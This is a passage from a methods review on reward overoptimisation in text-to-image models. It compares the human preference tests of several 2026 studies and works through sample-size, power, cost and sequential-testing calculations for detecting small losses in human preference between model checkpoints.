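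Two of the studies report that human preference rose with the proxy reward. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available image generator, to draw coloured shapes exactly as instructed. In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a generator against a learned score for prompt matching, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. *GRPO-Guard* and *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* propose ways to prevent overoptimisation and use human tests to compare them with existing methods.

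| Study | Reward trained on | Proxy gain | Compared with | Prompts | Ratings per prompt | Raters | Win rate, ties as half (95% interval) | Minimum detectable margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Program that checks shapes | 2.8% to 28.3% of scenes correct | Original model | 160 | 3 | 3 | 71.6% (65.9–77.1) | 8.0 points |
| Li and colleagues | Shapes plus GenEval2 | 3.9% to 21.8% of scenes correct | Model trained on GenEval2 alone | 160 | 3 | 3 | 58.6% (52.6–64.6) | 8.6 points |
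| Jin and colleagues | Learned four-part score | Shown as curves | Model before reward training | 400 | – | – | 70.7% (about 66–75) | 7 points |
| *GRPO-Guard* | Object checks; text reading | 0.63 to 0.95; 0.58 to 0.93 | Existing method, same reward | 100 pairs | – | – | Shown as a chart | 14 points |
| *Manifold Drift* | Text reading | 0.59 to 0.87 | Several baselines | 30 | 1 | 1, an author | Shown as a chart | 25 points |

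A dash means that the paper doesn't state the figure alongside the result. The margins for Li and colleagues come from their published intervals. The other margins, and the interval for Jin and colleagues, were calculated assuming one independent judgment per pair. Every margin treats the raters as fixed, so the margin for a claim about people in general would be larger.

### Gains that people noticed

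Li and colleagues compute the reward with a program that uses no learned model. Each prompt describes a simple scene, such as three red circles to the left of two blue squares, and the program checks the counts, colours, sizes and positions in the generated image. After training on easy scenes, the generator met every requirement in 28.3% of the test scenes, up from 2.8%. Because it was trained only on flat shapes, it could easily have become worse at drawing everything else.

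Three annotators then judged the same pairs of images without knowing which model had made them. Both images in a pair started from the same random seed, and each annotator saw the pairs in a different random order. Apart from the prompts about shapes, the comparison used 160 prompts from four collections, including requests for lettering and everyday objects. The trained model's win rate was 71.6%. The lower end of the interval is 65.9%, well above 50%, so the result rules out a loss, at least for these annotators.

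The same annotators also compared two models trained on GenEval2, a reward for following prompts about real objects. The model that had also trained on shapes won 58.6% of the time. The interval for this result also excludes win rates below 50%, but the intervals for most of the four individual prompt collections don't. Each collection supplied only 40 prompts, and the interval for GenEval, for example, runs from 45.0% to 69.6%. The four win rates range from 56.7% to 62.9%, a narrower spread than sampling error alone would usually produce. The test therefore gives no sign that the extra training harmed results on any one collection, although it could have missed a moderate loss.

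The published intervals also give a rare estimate of the prompt correlation for images. If the 480 judgments in the GenEval2 comparison had been independent, the standard error would have been about 2.2 points. The interval implies 3.1 points, a design effect of about 2, which with three ratings per prompt means a correlation of about 0.5. This estimate includes the effect of the particular images, because all three annotators saw the same pair. It excludes the average difference between the two models, so it is a better guide for comparing checkpoints than the correlations derived earlier from raw agreement. Collecting one judgment on each of 480 prompts would have lowered the minimum detectable margin from 8.6 points to about 6.

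Resampling prompts doesn't account for differences between annotators. If the rater correlation is 0.05, having only three annotators adds a standard error of about 6.5 points. The interval for the comparison with the original model would then run from roughly 58% to 85%, which still excludes a loss, but the interval for the GenEval2 comparison would run from 45% to 73%, which includes one.

Li and colleagues report that each annotator favoured the shape-trained model on every collection in both comparisons. This is weaker evidence about other people than it seems, because with a rater correlation of 0.05 and an average win rate of 58.6%, three randomly chosen people would all lean towards the same winner about half the time. The advantage over the original model probably extends beyond these annotators, but the smaller advantage over GenEval2 training may not.

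Jin and colleagues used a learned reward. Professional annotators graded images using a detailed guide, and the researchers trained a large model to predict the grades. They then trained a smaller model to reproduce the large model's scores and used it as the reward. Its score is differentiable, so the training program can calculate how each of the generator's parameters affects the score and adjust them to raise it. All four parts of the score rose over 10,000 training steps.

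In the human test, annotators compared images from the optimised model and its starting point on the 400 held-out prompts used for those reward curves, without knowing which model had made each image. The percentage of verdicts favouring the optimised model was 41.3 points higher than the percentage against it, which gives a win rate of 70.7% when ties count as half. Excluding ties would raise the win rate, for example to 76% if a fifth of the verdicts were ties.

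The paper's human-evaluation section gives no interval, but the result is strong enough that a rough calculation will do. If each prompt produced one verdict, the interval would be widest with no ties, running from about 66% to 75%. Even with only three annotators and a rater correlation of 0.05, the result would be three standard errors from an even split. The annotators' preference for the optimised model is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. It may be weaker evidence of the public's taste if the annotators learned to judge images from the same grading guide that shaped the reward.

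### Collapse that a few dozen judgments reveal

*Manifold Drift* used a reward that measured only how accurately an image showed the requested words. For each prompt, the original model generated 64 images, and a text-reading program ranked them by this accuracy. One high-ranked and one low-ranked image formed a training pair, so the training data contained no human preferences.

An existing method, FlowDPO, raised the text score from 0.59 to 0.70 with these pairs but lowered the HPSv3 preference score from 8.68 to 6.83. The model also became worse at drawing the right objects, and its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.46. On a second generator, FLUX.2-klein, the text score rose from 0.55 to 0.83 while HPSv3 fell from 9.07 to 7.88.

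These changes depend on guidance, a setting that controls how strongly the generator follows the prompt. The figures for Stable Diffusion come from a guidance of 4.5. At 2.0, the same training raised HPSv3 from 5.38 to 7.18, because the original model does badly at that setting. With each model at the better of the two settings, HPSv3 still falls from 8.68 to 7.18. A human test also requires a choice of guidance, and using one setting for both models can favour the model it suits. A developer deciding which checkpoint to release should compare them at the settings that users would get.

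The human test in *Manifold Drift* used the first 30 prompts of the test set. One of the authors judged text accuracy and visual quality separately and could answer "tie". The published protocol doesn't mention hiding which method made each image. With 30 non-tied answers, a split must be at least 21 to 9 to be significant.

A small sample can be enough to reveal a collapse in quality. If people prefer the original model 90% of the time, 12 judgments give 80% power. For the same power, an 80% preference takes about 20 judgments and a 70% preference about 50. These numbers also apply to video clips and recordings, since the calculation uses only wins and losses. One rater may be enough when nearly everyone would agree that an image is ruined, but that rater shouldn't know which method made it.

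*GRPO-Guard* reports that training on a text-reading score gradually filled the pictures with lettering, as it did in *GDRO*. It also reports that a different training method left horizontal and vertical stripes across images from another generator, FLUX.1-dev.

Evaluators compared 100 pairs of images from *GRPO-Guard*'s method and the existing methods, and preferred the new method on image quality and overall. They didn't compare either with the original model, so the new method may only have damaged quality less than the existing methods did. Scores on the paper's automatic measure suggest that it sometimes reduced quality. After training on GenEval, the new method scored 11% below the original model, compared with 16% below for the existing method.

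The amount of damage depends on the training set-up as well as the reward. Li and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a text-reading score, using Flow-GRPO, the algorithm that *GRPO-Guard* modifies. They kept the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which the *GRPO-Guard* experiments omit. The text score reached about 0.95 in both runs. ImageReward fell by 23% in the *GRPO-Guard* run but rose by 7% in Li and colleagues' run. HPSv3 fell by 1% in the latter. The two studies scored different prompts, so the comparison is rough.

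Mixed results like these don't show whether people would slightly prefer the model or the original. Twenty judgments would also be too few to tell, and Li and colleagues' annotators didn't judge this model.

### Why a second automatic score can miss the damage

Image researchers also use automatic "gold" scores in place of human judgments, as Gao and colleagues did for text. *GRPO-Guard* builds one from HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. It divides each score by the original model's score and averages the three results, so the original model scores 1.00. The table shows the results of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the existing method on three different rewards.

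| Reward trained on | Proxy reward | Composite "gold" score |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval (counts, colours and positions of objects) | 0.63 to 0.94 | 1.00 to 0.84 |
| Text reading | 0.58 to 0.94 | 1.00 to 0.88 |
| PickScore | 21.5 to 23.1 | 1.00 to 1.16 |

The first two rows look like overoptimisation, and the last looks like a real improvement. However, *GRPO-Guard* reports that the PickScore-trained model produces distorted bodies and nearly identical faces from different seeds.

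A simple model explains how the gold score can rise anyway. Let $\Delta Q$ be the change in human-perceived quality, and let $\Delta E$ be the increase in the proxy that comes from features people don't value. If the gold score also credits a share $c$ of those features, its change is

$$\Delta G = \Delta Q + c\,\Delta E.$$

Suppose quality falls by 1 and the wrongly credited features add 5 to the proxy. A gold score with $c = 0$ correctly falls by 1. With $c = 0.5$ it rises by 1.5, and with any $c$ above 0.2 it rises even though quality fell. Averaging several scores reduces only the errors they don't share.

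Rewards based on reading text or counting objects have little in common with the three scores in the composite, so $c$ is probably small for them. PickScore has much more in common with those scores. Jin and colleagues note that most early preference scores, including PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, build on similar image-and-text encoders. Hong and colleagues found that several such scores barely change when objects are distorted, which is one error they could share.

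*Manifold Drift* makes a related argument about which rewards cause visible harm. A text-reading reward scores only the text in an image, so training on it does obvious damage to the rest. PickScore responds to the whole image, so training on it may do harm that nobody notices because the pictures still look good. The paper tests only the text reward on real images, so the claim about PickScore is still a conjecture. If it is right, small reversals are most likely under the rewards for which other preference scores are the least reliable check.

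A gold score can also wrongly indicate that quality has dropped. After Li and colleagues trained their model on shapes, HPSv2.1 fell from 0.300 to 0.294, and a separate aesthetic score fell from 5.517 to 5.483. But HPSv3, ImageReward and PickScore all rose, and the annotators preferred the trained model 71.6% of the time. A researcher using HPSv2.1 as the gold score would have reported a quality reversal instead of the gain measured by HPSv3.

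The fall in HPSv2.1 may still reflect a real loss of visual quality. In one of the paper's examples, the shape-trained model draws a vase as a flat outline with no shading. Annotators chose the image they preferred given the prompt, so a model could win by following the prompt better even if its images looked worse. Asking about accuracy and appearance separately, as *Manifold Drift* did, would show whether that happened.

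Automatic scores are also least reliable when two images are close in quality. Jin and colleagues' reward model agreed with human grades on 98.0% of pairs whose grades differed by more than half a point, but on only 88.6% of all non-tied pairs, so its accuracy on the closer pairs must have been below 88.6%.

A short human test could have resolved the PickScore case. Under the usual conversion from scores to win rates, an increase of 1.6 means people should choose the new model about 83% of the time. If people had no preference, about 20 judgments would suffice to reject that prediction with 90% power. *GRPO-Guard*'s human test covered the GenEval and text-reading rewards but not PickScore.

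### Reversals too small for these tests

The table gives each test's power to detect a loss of two or five points, assuming fixed raters and no ties. The exception is the test by Li and colleagues, whose interval already reflects ties and clustering by prompt.

| Study | Power against a two-point loss | Power against a five-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, if each prompt had one verdict | 11% | 48% |
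| Li and colleagues | 10% | 37% |
| *GRPO-Guard*, if each pair had one verdict | 5% | 14% |
| *Manifold Drift* | 5% | 7% |

None of the tests comes close to 80% power, even to detect a five-point loss. Li and colleagues would have needed about 470 prompts instead of 160 to reach that power with the same three annotators rating every pair. If we treat those annotators as a sample from a larger population and assume a rater correlation of 0.05, the power of the 160-prompt test falls from 37% to about 11%.

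Low power to detect small losses doesn't weaken the evidence for large gains. An interval from 66% to 77% rules out a preference for the original model among these annotators, even though the same test would probably miss a true win rate of 48%. The two successful studies are therefore good evidence against a reversal between the start and the end of training.

These results don't show how human preference changed during training. It could have peaked halfway through and then fallen, leaving the final model well ahead of the original but slightly behind an earlier checkpoint. If the final model won 48% of comparisons with the peak checkpoint, the two might win 71.6% and 73.2% of comparisons with the original under the Bradley–Terry model, and neither study could distinguish those rates. None of the four human tests reports a comparison between two checkpoints from one training run. Kim and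 colleagues' 2024 rule for choosing a checkpoint can't detect a fall in human preference because it counts wins on the proxy score.

Li and colleagues' results include a good candidate for a small reversal, although between two training runs rather than two checkpoints. A second model, trained on harder scenes, met every requirement in 46.6% of the test scenes, compared with 28.3% for the model trained on easy ones. But it scored lower on eight of the ten other automatic measures, including HPSv3 (8.00 compared with 8.28) and ImageReward (1.109 compared with 1.114). Most of the differences are small, and the scores have the limits described above, so people might prefer either model. The human study included only the model trained on easy scenes.

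The choice of models also affects what the literature can show. Li and colleagues and Jin and colleagues introduced new rewards, so they had reason to test models they expected to do well. *GRPO-Guard* and *Manifold Drift* introduced remedies, so their case depended on existing methods failing visibly. A developer might have stopped those training runs much earlier. Results chosen for either purpose will tend to be large, and four such studies can't show how often ordinary reward training causes a loss of a few points.

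A pairwise test that compares single images can miss a loss of variety, however many judgments it collects. *GRPO-Guard* found that its PickScore-trained baseline generated nearly the same face from every seed. A rater who sees one image from each model can't see this repetition, and may even prefer that model's image. Showing each rater a few images from each model, made from the same prompt with different seeds, would make the repetition visible. Each judgment would then compare the models on variety as well as on the quality of single images, though the number of judgments needed would still depend on the preference margin.

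## A sample-size calculation for a two-point reversal

In the design worked out here, detecting a true win rate of 48% takes about 6,800 judgments, each on a different prompt, and costs roughly $2,300 in rater pay. Detecting a true win rate of 45% takes about 1,100 judgments and costs about $360.

### The design

A developer has an early and a late checkpoint of an image model. The late one has a much higher proxy reward, and the developer wants to know whether people like its images less. Raters compare images from the two checkpoints and must choose one. The test is two-sided at the 5% level, with 80% power to detect a win rate of 48%. Each rater makes 40 judgments.

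The calculation also assumes a prompt correlation of 0.2, as in earlier examples, and a rater correlation of 0.01, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between raters. This rater correlation is lower than the values of 0.03 to 0.16 measured for speech and stories. Raters' preferences may vary less when they compare two checkpoints of the same model, but those measurements don't show whether they do.

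The binomial formula gives 4,906 independent judgments. With $R$ ratings per prompt, the design effect is

$$D = 1 + (R-1)\times 0.2 + 39 \times 0.01,$$

which is 1.39 for one rating per prompt, 1.79 for three and 3.19 for ten. Multiplying 4,906 by these values gives the first three rows of the table. The other rows repeat the calculation for a five-point loss, which takes 785 independent judgments.

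| True loss | Ratings per prompt | Prompts | Judgments | Raters | Pay to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 | 6,820 | 6,820 | 171 | $2,270 |
| 2 points | 3 | 2,927 | 8,781 | 220 | $2,930 |
| 2 points | 10 | 1,565 | 15,650 | 392 | $5,220 |
| 5 points | 1 | 1,092 | 1,092 | 28 | $360 |
| 5 points | 3 | 469 | 1,407 | 36 | $470 |
| 5 points | 10 | 251 | 2,510 | 63 | $840 |

A developer with only 500 prompts can't reach 80% power to detect a two-point loss. However many ratings each prompt gets, differences between prompts leave a standard error of at least one point. The loss is therefore at most two standard errors from zero, and power can't exceed about 52%. Thirty ratings per prompt, or 15,000 judgments, would give 45% power. The same 500 prompts are more than enough to detect a five-point loss.

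The pay of about 33 cents per judgment is based on the piano listening study by Wang and colleagues and excludes all other study costs. Images are also quicker to judge than music. In the eye-tracking study described earlier, people took about 11 seconds per pair, so 40 judgments would take under ten minutes. At the ten cents per rating assumed in an earlier example, the two-point study would cost about $680.

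At 33 cents per judgment, one rating per prompt is the cheapest choice unless a new prompt and its pair of images cost more than about 11 cents. Shortening sessions from 40 judgments per rater to 20 saves more. It reduces the total from 6,820 judgments to about 5,840, though the developer has to recruit 292 people instead of 171.

Some people will drop out. Wang and colleagues prepared more sessions than they needed and balanced them in advance, so that the first people to finish would still cover the pairs of systems evenly. They also told listeners who heard little difference to pick the slightly closer clip and report low confidence. If the developer offers a tie option instead and 21% of answers are ties, the study needs about 8,600 answers.

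The five-point study with 28 raters is slightly too small, because the normal approximation underestimates the required sample size when there are so few raters. A $t$-test requires about 1,170 judgments from 30 raters.

### Checking the power by simulation

Simulation can confirm these figures and can handle designs that the formula doesn't cover, such as raters with unequal workloads. Card and colleagues give a general procedure, which looks like this for the two-point study:

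1. **Choose the effects.** Set the true win rate to 48%, the correlations to 0.2 and 0.01, and the numbers of prompts, ratings per prompt and judgments per rater.
2. **Draw prompts and raters.** Give each prompt a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.309. Give each rater one with variance 0.016.
3. **Generate judgments.** Assign each rater 40 different prompts. For each judgment, add the prompt's number, the rater's number, a fresh random number with variance 0.675, and −0.050. The newer checkpoint wins if the sum is positive.
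4. **Fit the planned analysis.** Calculate the win rate, its standard error with clustering by rater (and by prompt, if prompts have several ratings), and the p-value.
5. **Count rejections.** Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. Power is the share of runs with a significant result in favour of the older checkpoint.
6. **Vary the assumptions.** Change the win rate and the correlations, and run the simulation again.

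The variances in step 2 come from $\sin(\pi\rho/2)$, which converts a correlation between wins into a correlation between the hidden sums when the win rate is near 50%. The three variances add up to 1, and the −0.050 makes the sum positive 48% of the time. With 5,000 runs, the estimated power has a margin of error of about one percentage point.

Step 5 ignores significant results in the wrong direction, as Card and colleagues' procedure does. The developer should also run the simulation with a true win rate of 50% and count significant results in both directions. If more than about 5% of runs are significant, the planned analysis is faulty.

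The power calculation here requires assuming only a win rate and two correlations. To simulate studies in which people grade each output separately, Card and colleagues had to set seven values, including how much raters and items vary in their response to each model. They recommend calculating power for a range of values because nobody knows the true ones. The table does this with the formula, keeping the sample sizes planned above for the two-point loss.

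| What is different from the plan | 1 rating per prompt | 3 ratings | 10 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Prompt correlation is 0.4 | 80% | 72% | 61% |
| Rater correlation is 0.05 | 49% | 54% | 63% |
| True win rate is 49% | 29% | 29% | 29% |

With one rating per prompt, the prompt correlation has no effect on the required sample size, but a mistake about the rater correlation can change it substantially. If the rater correlation could realistically be 0.05, the developer should plan for about 14,500 judgments at 40 per rater, or 9,600 at 20 per rater.

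### What a pilot can estimate

A pilot of 50 to 100 judgments shows how long people take, whether they understand the instructions and whether the software records their answers correctly. It also gives a rough estimate of the tie rate. If the true rate is 20%, the estimate from a pilot of 100 will usually fall between 12% and 28%. As shown earlier, a pilot this size is also large enough to reveal a collapse in quality.

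Pilot sessions should be as long as the real ones, because people's choices can change during a session. In the gambling task that Baker and colleagues reanalysed, participants favoured the bad decks for about the first 20 choices and the good ones by the end. When the researchers kept the choices in order, power fell almost to zero at around 60 choices, where the early and late preferences cancelled out. Raters' preferences could change similarly if they notice after 15 pairs that one checkpoint keeps producing the same face.

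The margin in a pilot is a poor basis for the final sample size, although Lee recommends using it. Suppose the newer checkpoint's true win rate is 48% and the pilot has 100 judgments. About half of such pilots will show a gap of at least four points from an even split, in either direction. For those pilots, the binomial formula gives at most 1,230 independent judgments, a quarter of the 4,906 needed to detect the true two-point gap, so the final study has at most 29% power. Nearly a third of all such 100-judgment pilots will wrongly put the newer checkpoint ahead.

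A pilot this small can't measure the correlations either. With two ratings on each of 50 prompts, the standard error of the prompt correlation is 0.14. With ten raters making ten judgments each, the standard error of the rater correlation is about 0.05, which is too large to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from one of 0.05.

The main study can estimate the rater correlation while it is running. After the first 50 raters and 2,000 judgments, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.007. Someone outside the team can calculate the correlation and report only that number. The team can't tell from it which checkpoint is ahead, because swapping the two labels leaves it unchanged. Using it to adjust the sample size therefore barely affects the false-positive rate. If the estimate is 0.03, the study needs about 10,600 judgments at 40 per rater.

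### Stratifying the prompts

Stratified sampling divides the prompts into groups, such as portraits, street scenes and images with lettering, and takes a fixed number from each. This prevents the sample from containing too many prompts of one type by chance. With one rating per prompt, it removes the variance caused by differences between the groups' win rates.

Differences between the groups usually account for only a small part of the variance of a judgment. For them to account for 5%, the groups' win rates would need a standard deviation of 11 points, and the two-point study would then need about 6,570 judgments instead of 6,820. Stratifying in proportion to the groups' sizes is still worth doing because it takes almost no extra work.

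Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, tested stratification on translation grades. They used grades on 5% to 50% of a test set to try to predict the average grade one person would give the whole set. Sampling proportionally from each document reduced the average error from 0.171 to 0.158 for German and from 0.290 to 0.250 for Chinese. Grouping by automatic scores instead of by document worked about as well.

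In theory, sampling more heavily from groups with more variable grades reduces error further, but it can increase error when the variability estimates are wrong. When Saldías and colleagues estimated the variability from automatic scores, the errors rose to 0.213 and 0.356, worse than with simple random sampling. Updating the estimates after each new grade also did worse than random sampling. The method would help even less in a forced-choice test, because a judgment has nearly the same variance in every group whose win rate is close to 50%.

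### Choosing prompts where the outputs differ

Two checkpoints often produce nearly the same image, and choices between near-identical images are nearly random. *Compare without Despair* (2024) proposes scoring prompts by how suitable they are for comparing two models. A prompt scores high when the two models' outputs differ from each other and at least one model's outputs resemble one another. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) describes a simpler rule that selects the items whose automatic scores vary most between models.

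Suppose that the two checkpoints produce near-identical images for half the prompts and raters split evenly on them, while the newer checkpoint wins 46% of judgments on the other half. Its overall win rate is then 48%. A study that uses only the prompts where the images differ has to detect a four-point loss instead of a two-point one, so it needs about 1,700 judgments instead of 6,820.

However, it estimates the loss only on prompts where the outputs differ. To relate this to an overall loss of two points, the developer has to know what share of prompts was eligible and assume people have no preference on the rest. That assumption is risky if the developer uses the proxy reward to select prompts, because the largest score differences may occur where training exploited the reward most, and the newer checkpoint could be slightly better everywhere else.

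The developer could instead sample the excluded prompts at a lower rate and weight them up to compensate, but under forced choice this makes the estimate less precise. Guesses about near-identical images are as variable as real preferences, so a study that puts four fifths of its judgments on one half of the prompts needs about 40% more judgments than one that splits them evenly. Selection therefore suits a developer who only wants to know whether training has done any damage. For a claim about prompts in general, an ordinary random sample is better, though the developer can count pairs of exactly identical images as ties without showing them to anyone.

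### Planned interim looks

Testing the results before data collection ends requires a stricter significance threshold, because each extra test raises the false-positive rate. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on comparing robot controllers, links many common forms of p-hacking (testing until something is significant) to stopping without this correction.

Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look, which with three looks is 2.29 standard errors instead of 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming method lowers the threshold at each look, from 3.47 to 2.45 to 2.00. Both need a larger maximum sample than a single test to keep 80% power. The table shows the totals, assuming one rating per prompt and new raters and prompts in each of the three batches.

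| Plan | Maximum judgments | Average if the true win rate is 48% | Average if the checkpoints are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 6,820 | 6,820 | 6,820 |
| Pocock, three looks | 7,950 | 5,580 | 7,790 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, three looks | 6,940 | 5,840 | 6,900 |

The O'Brien–Fleming plan is the better choice. It reduces the average sample size by about 14% if the loss is real and adds hardly anything if there is none. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) mentions reports of large savings from Pocock's method in pairwise comparisons. However, *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten language-model tests, notes that savings depend on how different the models are. Similar models may need almost the full test.

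Some methods remain valid however often the researcher looks at the data, but they require stronger evidence at any given sample size. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied such a method to nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The method left five pairs unresolved, compared with four for an ordinary fixed-sample test. A developer who can schedule three looks has little reason to use a method that allows unlimited looks.

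Early stopping also makes the size of the loss harder to estimate. At the first Pocock look, the observed loss must be at least 2.6 points to be significant, so any study that stops there overestimates a two-point loss. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that two runs of the same test may stop at different points, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

### Automatic scores as a covariate

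An automatic score can reduce the number of human judgments without replacing them. The developer scores the image pairs for a large pool of prompts and sends a random sample of them to raters. If the sampled pairs happen to have unusually low scores, the win rate is probably too low as well, and the developer adjusts it upwards:

$$\hat p_{\text{adj}} = \bar y - \alpha\,(\bar s_{\text{judged}} - \bar s_{\text{all}}).$$

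Here $\bar y$ is the human win rate, and the two $\bar s$ terms are the average score differences between the checkpoints, one over the judged pairs and the other over the whole pool. The best weight $\alpha$ is the covariance of scores and judgments divided by the variance of the scores. The adjustment averages to zero over random samples, so a biased score doesn't bias the result.

If $r$ is the correlation between the score and individual human judgments, the adjustment saves a fraction $r^2$ of the judgments when the pool is very large and judgments are independent. A correlation of 0.3 therefore saves 9%. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) measured this saving for comparisons between chatbots. Four automatic judges saved between 5.7% and 12.2% on average, and resampling the human votes confirmed that the reduction in error matched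 the formula. Training one of the judges on human votes about other chatbots raised its saving from 8.3% to 24.8% on Chatbot Arena, but only from 7.5% to 12.6% on MT-Bench.

In the two-point study, the saving is smaller than 9% because the score does not reduce variation between raters. With $r = 0.3$ and a pool ten times as large as the judged sample, the requirement falls from 6,820 judgments to about 6,420. This saves about $130 in pay, but the extra images cost nearly $580 at one cent per pair. A pool twice as large as the judged sample saves about $74 and costs $66, so the method barely pays for itself. It makes more sense if the developer has already generated the images for another purpose, or if the raters are expensive experts.

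*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends dropping an automatic judge whose squared correlation with human raters is below 0.2. A score with $r = 0.3$ falls below that threshold, as does every average result in Zhou and colleagues' experiments except the 24.8%. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) advises using scores first to organise a simple human sample, and adding a correction only if it improves the result at the full cost of the evaluation. Grouping prompts by score difference before sampling uses the same information as the adjustment, so their savings can't simply be added together.

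Prediction-powered inference is a closely related method. Its basic version fixes $\alpha$ at 1, which can increase the variance when the score is weak. If $r$ is 0.3 and the automatic verdicts vary as much as the human ones, the variance rises by 40%. Estimating $\alpha$ from the data avoids this.

Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating the saving from a small set of human judgments, but a pilot of 100 judgments is too small to decide whether the method is worthwhile. If the correlation in the pilot is 0.3, the 95% interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.47, so the saving could be anywhere from 1% to 22%.

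Overoptimisation may weaken the correlation between the proxy reward and human choices. The proxy reward can be higher for the newer checkpoint on nearly every prompt, and if the gain is three points or more, the usual conversion from score difference to win rate predicts a win rate above 95% for almost every pair. These predictions vary too little to explain why people prefer different checkpoints on different prompts. The raw score differences vary more, but the largest may come from features that people don't value. If the correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the reduction in sample size, assuming independent judgments, falls from 9% to 1%. A score not used in training is a better candidate, provided the developer measures its correlation with human choices between these two checkpoints.
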